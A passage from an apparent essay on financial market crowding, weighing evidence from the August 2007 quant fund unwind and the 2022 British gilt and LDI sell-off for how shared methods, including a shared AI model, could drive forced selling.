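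The list may also leave out some harmful episodes. Crowded trades can unwind without an official inquiry, especially if the losses fall on secretive funds and the main share indices hardly move. Researchers learned much of what they know about August 2007 by simulating trades that the funds had never disclosed. Counting only famous crises could therefore understate how often crowding causes losses, even while it overstates the danger of sharing a method.

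Comparisons within a single episode avoid part of this problem, because they include firms that did not have to sell. In 2022 British life insurers had obligations like those of pension schemes but sold almost no gilts, and pooled LDI funds sold a larger share of their gilts than single-client funds did. Both comparisons suggest that access to cash affected how much firms sold, and that inference does not depend on how many shared methods have been harmless. But they cover only firms that were already in a crisis, so they are better evidence about what worsens forced selling than about how often a shared AI model would trigger it.
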